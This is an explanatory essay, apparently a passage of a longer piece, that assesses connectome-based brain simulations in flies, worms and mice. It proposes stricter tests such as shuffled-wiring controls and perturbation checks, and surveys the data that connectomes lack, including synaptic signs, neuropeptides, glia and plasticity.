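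Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could fill the same role. Nichele's experiments support this, since randomised worm connectomes often outperformed real ones when only an output stage was trained. The same problem affects any model with a flexible trained interface, because the better the interface is at producing the desired behaviour, the less that behaviour depends on the network it is connected to.

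The sphinx is only an indirect criticism of Eon, because Eon connected its inputs and outputs to neurons with known roles in taste, touch, turning and feeding, whereas the sphinx's connections were deliberately meaningless. The sphinx still shows that lifelike walking is not evidence of a correct brain model. Brunton and colleagues recommend basing such models' connections between brain and body on biology, and using the models to make predictions that experiments can test.

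### Does a fly's real wiring help at all?

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared real and altered wiring under the same training. They used the fly's brain connectome as the core of a walking controller and kept its connection weights fixed. They trained almost everything else: an encoder that sends the same summary of the senses to every sensory neuron, a set of hidden properties for each neuron, a shared rule for updating the neurons, and a decoder that reads all the output neurons. They first trained the network to imitate an existing controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

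They measured how far the fly's orientation strayed from its target, in degrees:

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real connectome | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random connections | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The real wiring also learned faster. The comparison was slightly uneven because the connectome had weights based on synapse counts, while connections in the rewired and random networks all had equal strength. But Jin and colleagues report that the connectome still beat every alternative after they removed its weights.

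This is good evidence that the pattern of connections in a fly's brain is useful for controlling a fly's body, but not that the model works like a fly. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as an excitatory neurotransmitter, although it often inhibits in the fly's brain. Many connections therefore probably had the wrong sign and training compensated for them. The rewired network also walked, with an average error only about three degrees larger on the straight course, a difference few people would notice in a video.

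### The male fly and the games

The male fly map of September 2026 has 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research. Modellers can use it to follow signals from the brain through the nerve cord to the motor neurons, without inserting a separate walking controller at the neck. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior new embodied connectome reveals*.

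Within days, hobbyists had posted videos of the simulated fly playing the shooting game *Doom*, working in *Minecraft*, controlling a robot, and slicing blocks to music in *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the source code where it was available and concluded, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said it was overtrained on one track, did not generalise to others, and made little use of what it saw.

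Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections. Mineault found the results fun but thought the connectome was "beside the point." If training adjusts thousands of connections until the network can play one song, the result is an artificial network that started with a fly's wiring.

At least one hobby project did close the loop between brain and body. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons, using the parameters from Shiu and colleagues. A webcam provides visual input, and the leg motor neurons on each side set the speed of a motor in a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors then stimulate neurons for balance and leg position. This avoids the sphinx's trained decoder, but the machine is a Strandbeest, whose mechanical linkages produce a walking movement whenever its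 motors turn. It can therefore show how the simulated nervous system controls speed or direction, but not whether that system can coordinate legs.

### Connecting the nerve cord to muscles

The nerve cord's simulated wiring can also produce a walking rhythm without a trained controller. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the nerve cord and stimulated its descending neurons in turn. The strongest driver of rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons was DNg100, which biologists already knew could make flies walk. By removing neurons from the simulation, the team isolated a circuit of two excitatory interneurons and one inhibitory interneuron, evidently the same one that Mahdavi and colleagues retested. The model, also from Brunton's laboratory, is a good example of the kind that the sphinx paper recommends,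 since it identifies particular cells that experimenters can silence.

A rhythm in motor neurons does not by itself make a body walk. In November 2026 Mason McGill, a researcher at the Janelia Research Campus who had worked on the visual model, presented a more complete system at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington. The Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements"; 许, 2026) describes how the team built a digital body from high-resolution images and joined it to the map of the nerve cord. They linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals.

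When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons that help adjust its gait became active in a pattern similar to that of living flies making such movements. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

McGill's model addresses the sphinx's main weakness, because anatomy determines which neuron controls which muscle. If the team did not fit the model to recordings of those descending neurons, the match is much stronger evidence than a realistic walk. But the model still uses machine learning to find its unknown values, and 许 mentions no comparison with rewired versions. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped build the female connectome, called the approach very promising and looked forward to trying the model after its release.

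### What a fair test would need

These studies used different controls, and none used all of them.

| Model | Compared with altered wiring? | Link between neurons and the task or body | Effects of switching neurons on or off checked in flies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shiu and colleagues | Yes, shuffled weights | Identified neurons, no training | Yes |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Yes, less detailed wiring | Trained decoder | No, compared with recordings |
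| Eon Systems | None published | Identified neurons, hand-set mappings, trained controllers | None published for the embodied fly |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes, rewired and random | Trained at both ends | No |
| Brunton and colleagues | Used a worm's wiring instead | Random input, trained output | Not applicable |

How much a comparison with shuffled wiring shows depends on how the wiring is shuffled. Randomly reassigning weights destroys nearly every strong route through the brain, so it is not very surprising that sugar signals then fail to reach MN9. Shiu and colleagues had also chosen the strength per synapse to suit the real wiring. A harder test would reset this strength for each shuffled brain and preserve the signs, the cell types and the number of connections per neuron. It would also include a check that the shuffled brain had not become so excitable that bitter tastes triggered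 feeding as well. In models with trained parts, every version should get the same amount of training.

Ideally, modellers would use anatomy to fix which sensors drive which neurons and which neurons drive which muscles before seeing how the model behaves, and keep those connections for every task. Retraining the decoder for each new brain instead tests how useful that brain is as a basis for training. It would also help to test the body with the brain bypassed. A few rules, such as "groom when dusty" and "eat on touching sugar", might be enough to reproduce the sequence in Eon's video. If so, a viewer could not tell from the behaviour whether the 50 million simulated synapses had contributed anything.

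Perturbation experiments are the best way to catch a model that gives the right output for the wrong reason. In the water-taste experiments, Shiu and colleagues silenced six neurons that the model predicted were needed for drinking, and five of them were. They also silenced five that were active in the model but not needed for drinking, and four of those made no difference. The second group mattered because a model that predicted every active neuron was essential would have done well on the first. An embodied model should face the same test with movement. If silencing a neuron makes a real fly drag one leg, silencing its counterpart should make the virtual fly drag the same leg, without retraining.

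Learning would be the hardest test. In these studies, a program outside the simulated animal does the reinforcement learning by adjusting the parameters over a huge number of simulated attempts, and then stops. A real fly can learn to avoid an odour after a short session that pairs it with electric shocks. Researchers could give a virtual fly the same session and test whether it then avoids that odour but not others, and whether silencing its counterparts of the neurons that store such memories in real flies prevents the learning. The brain models by Shiu and Eon would not learn to avoid the odour, because experience does not change their connections.

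## Does realistic firing in a simulated cortex amount to cognition?

The fly models have known inputs and outputs, so researchers can check whether a taste of sugar makes the model feed. Large models of mammalian cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, are usually harder to check because nobody has a connectome of a whole cortex and most of the models have no senses or muscles. Their builders have mostly judged them by how closely their activity resembles recordings from real brains. Several have produced a close resemblance without performing any task.

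### Why rhythms are weak evidence

Electrodes on the scalp pick up rhythms: delta waves of 1 to 3 cycles per second during sleep, alpha waves of about 10 in a resting person, and faster beta (about 20) and gamma (40 or more) waves. A simulation that produces the same rhythms looks lifelike, but making a rhythm takes very little. One of the two-neuron circuits described earlier, in which neuron 2 excites neuron 1 and neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2, had growth rates of −1 ± 2i in units of 1/τ. Its frequency is therefore

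f = 2/(2πτ) = 1/(πτ)

With τ at 20 milliseconds, the oscillation runs at about 16 cycles per second, roughly a beta rhythm. It dies away by itself, but random background input would keep restarting it.

The strength of a match as evidence that a model can think depends on how often models that can't think would match too. Suppose 90% of models that can think would show an alpha rhythm, and so would 80% of models that can't. Seeing the rhythm should then multiply the odds that a model can think by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

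Overall statistics also don't show which neuron does what. Randomly swapping firing patterns between neurons in a recording from the part of the cortex that controls movement would leave the average firing rate, the spread of rates and the rhythm of the summed activity unchanged. But the signals for lifting an arm would now travel down the wrong axons.

### A cortex assembled from three species

In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008), Izhikevich and Edelman simulated a cortex together with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to it. The model had a million neurons of 22 types and almost half a billion synapses. Its long-range connections came from scans of human brains, its local wiring from the visual cortex of cats, and its cells' firing properties from rats. The model also simulated learning by strengthening or weakening the synapses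 from excitatory cells depending on which neuron fired first.

At first the network fell silent within about a second, however many pulses the researchers used to start it. They then made every synapse release a little neurotransmitter at random, about once a second, and let the synapses adjust for half an hour of simulated time. After that, the activity continued without the random input. The main excitatory cells fired two or three times a second, as they do in animals. Delta and alpha rhythms appeared without being built in, and waves of activity crossed the cortex at about 0.1 metres per second, which is similar to the speed in anaesthetised rats but slower than in the motor cortex of monkeys.

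In Izhikevich and Edelman's simulated cortex, the beta rhythm was strong in the regions for movement and touch, even though the local wiring was the same everywhere. They concluded that differences between regions came mostly from the long-range connections, so the anatomy influenced the activity. But they also noted that much simpler networks were already known to produce delta, alpha and gamma rhythms. They did not report the model performing any task, and had not yet established how closely its responses to sensory signals resembled those of a real cortex.

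In another experiment, Izhikevich and Edelman ran the model twice from the same starting point, adding one extra pulse in one neuron the second time. Within half a second the two runs were completely different. They suggested this could mean either that individual pulses are too volatile to matter and only the statistics count, or that every pulse helps determine what the brain does at that moment.

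Rhythms are not a good test of function, whether every spike matters or only the statistics of firing do. A rhythm leaves out nearly all the information in individual spikes. Any statistics that matter have to describe how particular neurons respond to particular events, because a brain can have the same average firing rate while looking at two different things.

### The "cat-scale" simulation

In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a far larger simulation of cortex and thalamus. According to Modha (2009), it had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, exceeding the scale of a cat's cortex. It used 147,456 processors and ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a real brain. Each neuron was a single point without branches, and much of the wiring followed average connection patterns from cat cortex.

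The team gave the model a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo, and activity spread through its layers in a way that resembled what experimenters had seen in real brains. In other runs, the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. Modha stressed that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that the model was not learning the logo.

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, responded with an open letter to IBM. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reports that he accused the company of "mass deception of the public" and said the simulation did not even reach the level of an ant's brain. His main scientific objection, quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009), was that the simulation's "point neurons" lacked branches and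 detailed ion channels.

Part of the row was about publicity. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha kept correcting journalists who called the model a cat brain, and the Gordon Bell Prize, which the team had just won, rewards achievements in high-performance computing. The simulation was impressive as an exercise in spreading a calculation over 147,456 processors.

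The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski wrote in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010) that both teams' simulations resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy more than anything a cat does, since neither had sensory inputs or motor outputs. Both also lacked a spinal cord, a cerebellum, which organises movement, and an amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Markram's more detailed neurons addressed the complaint about point neurons, but not Sejnowski's.

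Greater size did not help either. IBM's 2009 simulation was about 200 times larger than the first in the series, which had 8 million neurons in 2006, but Modha described no cognitive task for either. The team predicted that a human-scale simulation might run in nearly real time by 2019. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations with simplified neurons have since approached the scale of the human brain on large computer clusters, but describe these as feasibility studies.

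### More realistic neurons

Six years later, Blue Brain published its own circuit in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015). The model covered 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue and reconstructed the shapes of 1,009. Software filled the volume with copies of these cells. It placed synapses where their branches overlapped, following measured rules about how many synapses cells form, rather than using a map of the circuit's actual wiring.

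When the researchers changed the simulated calcium level, the circuit switched sharply between firing in synchrony and firing more independently. At calcium levels near this switch, it reproduced several findings from living animals without further tuning. For example, some neurons fired along with the rest of the population ("choristers"), while others fired largely independently of it ("soloists").

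Many of these findings came from other regions of the cortex, in adult animals and sometimes in other species. Markram and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the model had captured something fundamental about cortical circuits. But findings shared across regions can't explain what a particular region does. If the cortex that handles touch and the cortex that handles vision both contain soloists and choristers, the presence of these cells can't explain why one region handles touch and the other vision.

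The closest the model came to a task was a test of whether single neurons responded differently to two stimuli that imitated the deflection of a whisker. Many did when the inputs were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. Their firing therefore carried information about which stimulus had been given, but nothing in the model used it to make a decision. The model also lacked plasticity, neuromodulation, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), and it did not reproduce the slow alternation between "up" and "down" states seen in living cortex.

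In 2015, Markram and colleagues reported that they had enlarged Blue Brain's simulated circuit to more than three times its standard size and found no new kinds of activity. These results give little support to Markram's statement to IEEE Spectrum that Blue Brain would eventually talk back, or to others' predictions that a scaled-up version would be generally intelligent.

In November 2025 another team simulated branching neurons across a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). IBM's first simulation, in 2006, had roughly as many neurons, but each neuron in the new model is far more realistic. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections in the mouse brain.

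The university calls the result a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex and suggests using it to study epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and even consciousness. But the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state, and neither announcement mentions a task. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of the project, called the simulation "only the first step", which seems right. It is a milestone in computing, but there is little evidence yet about whether the model processes information as a mouse does.

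Even a match to resting activity can depend on adjusting the model. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a network of 3.5 million neurons representing every area of one human hemisphere. The network reproduced some features of resting activity, as seen in single neurons and brain scans, when the researchers strengthened the synapses between areas.

### Spaun could do things because its designers told it how

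Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, is much smaller and can do much more. It takes images of digits and symbols as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include remembering a list of numbers and writing it out, counting on from a given number, reporting which digit came second in a list, and completing simple patterns.

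Eliasmith, Bekolay and colleagues (2015), in *Spaun*, describe it as 2.5 million spiking neurons organised into groups that each perform a function, such as working memory, action selection or motor processing. The designers chose the functions first and then calculated connections that would carry them out. Suppose a group of neurons represents a number x, and neuron j fires at a rate rⱼ(x). To send some function of x, such as 2x, to the next group, the designer finds the values dⱼ for which

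f(x) ≈ Σⱼ dⱼ rⱼ(x)

is as accurate as possible. The weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next group is then wᵢⱼ = eᵢdⱼ, where eᵢ sets how neuron i responds to the number it receives. The neurons fire irregularly and look fairly natural, but the designer has decided in advance what their firing will compute.

SciTechDaily reports that Spaun can't learn completely new tasks or handle inputs beyond the ten digits and a few symbols, and that it took hours to simulate one second. But it is more than a calculator. When the team removed neurons at the rate an ageing brain loses them, its performance declined much as people's does.

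| Model | Neurons | Where the connections came from | Tasks reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izhikevich and Edelman | 1 million | Human scans and cat anatomy, then plasticity | None |
| IBM's cat-scale model | 1.62 billion | Mostly average patterns in cat cortex, with plasticity | None |
| Markram and colleagues | About 31,000 | Rules applied to overlapping branches | None, though some neurons distinguished stimuli |
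| Fugaku mouse cortex | Almost 10 million | Databases on the mouse brain | None |
| Spaun | 2.5 million | Calculated to perform chosen functions | Eight |

IBM's model had about 650 times as many neurons as Spaun, so a lack of neurons does not explain why it couldn't count or remember a list. Spaun had connections suited to its tasks, which its designers derived from their theory of how such tasks work. This fits Allen and Greaves's view that modellers need to know how the parts work together. But modellers may be able to get suitable connections without such a theory, since an accurate enough copy of a brain would have that brain's connections. None of the other models in the table copied the connections of an individual brain.

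### The digital twin of a mouse's visual cortex

A model can also match a brain's activity closely without copying any of its connections. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice as they watched videos. They used more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice to train a deep neural network, the "core", which turns a video into visual features. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the smaller parts of the model, which account for where the mouse is looking, how its running and pupil size affect its brain activity, and which features each neuron responds to.

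They also made a model of this kind, often called a digital twin, for the mouse in the MICrONS project, which later mapped a cubic millimetre of the animal's visual cortex with an electron microscope. To measure the twin's accuracy, they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual responses to unseen videos, then divided it by the correlation a perfect model could reach, given how much the neurons' responses vary from one viewing to the next. The median neuron scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session. Squaring these figures suggests that the twin captured roughly 34% to 58% of the predictable variation.

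The twins of other mice also worked on kinds of images not used in training, such as still pictures, flashing dots and moving patches of stripes. With 16 minutes of video recordings from a new mouse, the model scored above 0.55 on the moving stripes, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. For the neurons that most strongly preferred lines at a particular angle, the predicted angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

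This is much better evidence than a rhythm, because each simulated neuron has to respond to the right images at the right time. If someone swapped the neurons' predicted responses around, the score would collapse. But the twin does not reproduce the cause of the responses. In simplified form, its prediction for neuron i is

yᵢ(t) = hᵢ(c(t))

where c(t) is the core's output and hᵢ is the part fitted to that neuron. No other neuron's activity appears in the equation. If a researcher sets neuron j to zero in the twin, every other neuron carries on as before, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse can affect all the cells it connects to. Suppose two neurons both respond to vertical stripes. The first might be driving the second, or both might be getting the signal from the thalamus. The twin would make the same predictions either way.

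The fitted parts do contain some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues used them to predict which of 11 types each neuron belonged to, and were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to videos tend to be connected. This correlation could arise because connections make neurons respond similarly, or because neurons that already respond alike are more likely to connect.

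The twin is useful for other purposes. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, for example, used it to study what visual neurons respond to. Wang and colleagues say it covers only parts of the visual system in mice passively watching a screen. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the twin is a simulation and not an emulation, and it has no behaviour of its own because its only output is a prediction of neural activity.

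### Were the simulations given a chance to think?

People who think emulation is possible can reply that the resting simulations should not have been expected to show signs of cognition, and that their failure to do so is no evidence that an accurate copy of a brain would fail too. The simulated cortex had nothing to see, no muscles to move and no connection to the rest of a brain, so it had no way to show what it could do. Even a person with a complete brain and realistic firing shows no signs of cognition in deep, dreamless sleep. The models also used average or artificially generated wiring, so they lacked whatever a particular animal had learned.

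This is a good reply, but it also means the simulations can't be used as evidence for emulation. The sleeping person shows that even in a real brain, realistic firing does not guarantee cognition at that moment.

Izhikevich and Edelman's model and IBM's both had synapses that changed with activity, but they had no task to learn and no consequences to learn from. Edelman argued that real brains depend on both a body and an environment, and built robots to study this. *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (Friedman, 2009) describes one called Darwin VII, a knee-high machine that picked up striped and spotted blocks and "tasted" them by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Its simulated brain gradually learned to pick up only blocks with the pattern that went with high conductance, which the designers had chosen as the reward.

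A body alone does not make a simulated cortex realistic, so researchers still have to test what the cortex does with the signals it gets. *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* describes a model of development before birth, in which a simulated cortex with 2.6 million neurons and plastic synapses received touch and vision signals. But the model's builders checked the cortex by comparing its resting activity, without any inputs, with that of real brains.

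### How to test a simulated piece of cortex

Visual cortex is probably the best place to start, since the MICrONS project has already recorded and mapped the same piece of it in one mouse. But that mouse only watched videos. A better test would use a mouse trained to make a choice, such as licking left when it sees stripes tilted one way and right when they tilt the other way. Researchers would record the neurons during the task, map the tissue, and build a model from the map and whatever other measurements they could make.

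If the mouse reports its choice by licking, a simulated cubic millimetre of its cortex needs a decoder to translate activity into a choice. A decoder trained on the simulation might solve the task itself, as it did when the worm's brain was connected to a fly's body. Instead, the modellers could train the decoder on the living mouse's neurons and apply it unchanged to the same neurons in the model. This would work only if the right simulated cells carried the right signals. The modellers would also have to supply realistic signals on the axons that enter the tissue from elsewhere, without those signals revealing the mouse's choice.

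One extra pulse changed Izhikevich and Edelman's model so much that we can't reasonably expect every pulse in the mouse model to match. But the mouse model should make each choice about as often as the mouse did. If the mouse chose correctly on 80% of trials with faint stripes and 95% with clear ones, the model's accuracy should also be lower for faint stripes, by a similar amount. A model that always chose correctly would detect stripes better than the mouse, so it would be a less accurate copy.

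As with the fly models, researchers should test a network with shuffled connections but the same cell types, firing rates and rhythms. They could also compare detailed neurons with point neurons in the same circuit, which is close to what Sejnowski wanted Markram and Modha to do. If both versions passed, the branches and ion channels that Markram insisted on would be unnecessary for this task.

After slicing a mouse's brain, researchers can still show new images to its digital twin and use the twin's predictions as an approximate answer key. They would have to test the effects of silencing neurons in the mouse while it was alive, because the twin has no connections through which those effects could spread.

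Learning would require a larger model. Suppose the researchers reversed the rule, so that the stripes that had meant "left" now meant "right". A mouse can adjust after enough rewarded and unrewarded attempts. To do the same, the simulation would need more than the visual cortex. It would also need the circuits that signal reward and choose actions, and its synapses would have to change in response to the rewards.

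## What would the missing software have to contain?

A connectome does not show how synapses respond to reward, and it lacks more basic information too. *The cyborg fly* (2026) describes a model that joins fly connectomes to simulated bodies, and lists many of these gaps. The model uses synapse counts in place of connection strengths, includes almost none of the electrical junctions between neurons, and has no neuromodulation or plasticity. Several of its muscle properties come from other insects.

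Such a gap is a serious obstacle only if filling it would change what the animal does and researchers can't recover the missing information from preserved tissue. By that standard, gaps involving the smallest components are the least serious.

### Synaptic signs and strengths

Signs matter because a synapse that excites a neuron in the model but inhibits it in the animal pushes activity in the wrong direction. In insects, even experts can't reliably tell from an electron micrograph which transmitter a synapse uses. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial neural network to choose among six transmitters, using image cubes 640 nanometres wide around synapses from fly cell types whose transmitter was already known. The network correctly classified 87% of synapses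 in neurons it had not seen. Taking the most common prediction across each neuron's synapses gave the right transmitter for 94% of neurons.

If mistakes at different synapses were independent, a vote among 30 or more synapses would almost never be wrong. The remaining 6% therefore suggests that the network gets certain neurons wrong consistently. For example, it assigned dopamine to the Kenyon cells, which help to store a fly's memories of odours, but these cells use acetylcholine. It also recognised only about a third of the cell types known to use serotonin. Even when the network identifies the transmitter correctly, the receptor must also be known to tell whether the synapse excites or inhibits.

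*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021) provides the best evidence that a synapse's strength is visible in preserved tissue. The researchers recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's strength was proportional to its size. A modeller could therefore estimate how strongly one neuron drives another by adding up the sizes of the synapses between them, and would need recordings only to set the overall scale.

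Older recordings were less encouraging. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that in pairs of rat neurons, the size of the response varied 20-fold but was only weakly related to the number of synapses. The experimenters attributed most of the variation to how likely each synapse was to release its transmitter. The older and newer findings may be compatible, because larger synapses tend to release transmitter more reliably. Synapse size may therefore capture what a count misses. Modellers of fly brains usually have only the counts. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* supports using them as a rough guide, but warns that two connections with the same count can differ in strength.

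Expansion microscopy can show more directly whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, swelled mouse brain tissue to about 16 times its original length, enough to resolve details about 20 nanometres wide. They then attached coloured antibodies to one protein found at excitatory synapses and another at inhibitory ones. On one stretch of dendrite they counted 501 excitatory synapses and 80 inhibitory ones. Two people also traced 37 stretches of axon and took a wrong turn in only one.

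Their largest volume was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours to image. At that speed, one microscope would need more than nine months to image a cubic millimetre. But nothing about the method suggests that signs and strengths cannot be measured.

### Ion channels and electrical synapses

Ion channels are harder to recover and may matter more, since changing only the cells disrupted the pyloric rhythm. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled one type of calcium channel and one type of glutamate receptor in tissue whose wiring they could also trace, so researchers can identify some of these proteins in preserved tissue.

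Labelling enough different proteins is difficult. According to *Thousandfold Expansion Microscopy*, most laboratories label three to five at a time. Specialised methods can label about 30 at a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, or up to 100 at a much coarser resolution. The chemical treatment that lets tissue swell can also destroy the sites where antibodies attach, and some proteins have no reliable antibody. Labels show where a channel is, but even a perfect label doesn't show how easily the channel opens, which can depend on chemical changes to the protein.

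An easier approach is to label just enough proteins to identify a cell's type, then look up how living cells of that type usually behave. Tavakoli and colleagues identified one class of inhibitory neuron this way. The look-up method has the averaging problem described earlier if cells of the same type differ in ways that compensate for each other.

Electrical synapses, or gap junctions, are fast and make neurons fire together. The giant fibre, a thick axon that triggers a fly's escape jump, passes on its signal largely through gap junctions, and flies with a mutation that removes these junctions fail to jump at a sudden shadow.

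Whether a connectome shows gap junctions depends on the animal and the images. The 1986 worm map included them, as *Family of FLP Peptides in Caenorhabditis elegans and Related Nematodes* notes. The fly model in *The cyborg fly* includes only those of the giant fibre and the halteres (the fly's balance organs), where the map already had labels. Tavakoli and colleagues used an antibody to find gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glial cell, but those between neurons would need a label for a different protein.

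### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

A neuromodulator can make one crab neuron switch between rhythms without any change in the wiring. In a model, the simplest way to include this is to let each neuron's gain depend on the chemicals around it:

gᵢ(t) = gᵢ⁰ (1 + Σₘ kᵢₘ cₘ(t))

Here gᵢ⁰ is neuron i's normal gain, cₘ is how strongly the local chemicals activate receptor type m, and kᵢₘ is how sensitive neuron i is to that activation. A modeller has to find the sensitivities and work out which neurons release each chemical, when, and how far it spreads.

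The worm is the only animal for which researchers have come close to a complete map of possible neuropeptide signals. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, built it from laboratory tests and gene activity, not from pictures of wiring. They began with a laboratory screen that had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptides and receptors, and kept 92 pairs of genes whose products reacted at realistic concentrations. They used measurements of gene activity to identify which kinds of neuron make each peptide and receptor. They then counted two neurons as linked if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a matching receptor, and their fibres are close enough together.

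To decide how close neurons had to be for a peptide to pass between them, the researchers looked for receptors that would have no purpose if peptides could not travel that far. For example, only the ASG neurons make a peptide called CAPA-1, and their axons lie in one layer of the nerve ring, the worm's main bundle of fibres. Neurons in all four layers have its receptor, so the peptide presumably drifts between layers. Of the 23 receptors they checked this way, 21 appeared on at least one neuron that does not touch any source of its peptide.

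| Network in the worm | Share of possible links present |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptides, within the same bundle of fibres | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, within the same region of the body | 44% |

There are 1,522 pairs of neurons with both a synapse and a possible peptide link. They make up about 5% of the peptide links in the more cautious version of the map, but about two-thirds of the roughly 2,300 synaptic links. So peptides could modify most of the wired connections and create many others. They also reach neurons that look isolated in the connectome, such as the CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses but exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) had already found, in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, that monoamine signals mostly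 travel outside the synaptic wiring, with a few neurons broadcasting to many.

A map of possible links shows little about how often neurons use them. The fitted worm model of 2024 predicted most of the reproducible activity without including peptides, although the signal propagation atlas suggests that some neurons communicate only through them. Those experiments tracked responses over seconds, but peptides often act for much longer. A model without peptides might therefore predict the next half-minute of activity well but miss the difference between hungry and full worms.

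Interfering with a single kind of peptide signal can change what a person does. For example, drugs that block the receptors for the neuropeptide orexin help people with insomnia to sleep. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues count 50 approved drugs that act on peptide receptors.

Preserved tissue shows little of this. An electron microscope can show the large, dark packets in which neurons store peptides, but not which of the fly's 50 or so peptides are inside, and *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* reports that there is no robust method for detecting peptide modulation. The worm map depended on biologists recognising each of the worm's 302 neurons and looking up which genes it uses. In a mouse or a human, they would have to look up genes by cell type or label the receptors in the same tissue as the wiring. Neither approach shows how much of each chemical was present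 at a given moment. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulatory signals in living animals.

### Glia

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, clear away used neurotransmitter, regulate ion concentrations, and supply neurons with energy. Some also help control behaviour. In larval zebrafish, cells called radial astrocytes respond when the fish tries to swim but does not move forward. After enough failed attempts, these cells make the fish stop trying. Fish without working astrocytes keep trying for longer.

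Zanichelli and colleagues describe the importance of glia for emulation as poorly understood. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes admits to knowing almost nothing about glia, but guesses that removing them would break many of the brain's computations. They interact with neurons in predictable ways, so evolution has probably made use of them. But if glia had never existed, Byrnes expects that evolution would have found a similar circuit without them. So someone designing a new brain could give the functions of glia to something else, whereas someone copying an existing brain would at least have to copy their effects.

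Electron microscopes show the shapes of glia about as well as those of neurons, and antibodies can mark their proteins. But researchers lack a good model of how glia respond to neurons, and they can get one only from living tissue.

### Plasticity and the brain's current state

A plasticity rule determines how experience changes a synapse, and a model without one, like Eon's virtual fly, can't learn. Many such rules have the form

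Δw = η × a_pre × a_post × m

where Δw is the change in the weight, η is the learning rate, a_pre and a_post are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and m is a signal such as dopamine that indicates whether the outcome was good.

Preserved tissue contains only the results of this process. Suppose two synapses both have a strength of 1.0. The first grows by 0.1 whenever its two neurons fire together, and the second grows by 0.1 only if a reward follows. They look identical in a scan. After ten joint firings without a reward, the first has a strength of 2.0 and the second is still at 1.0. A model with the wrong rule would behave correctly at first and then gradually go wrong.

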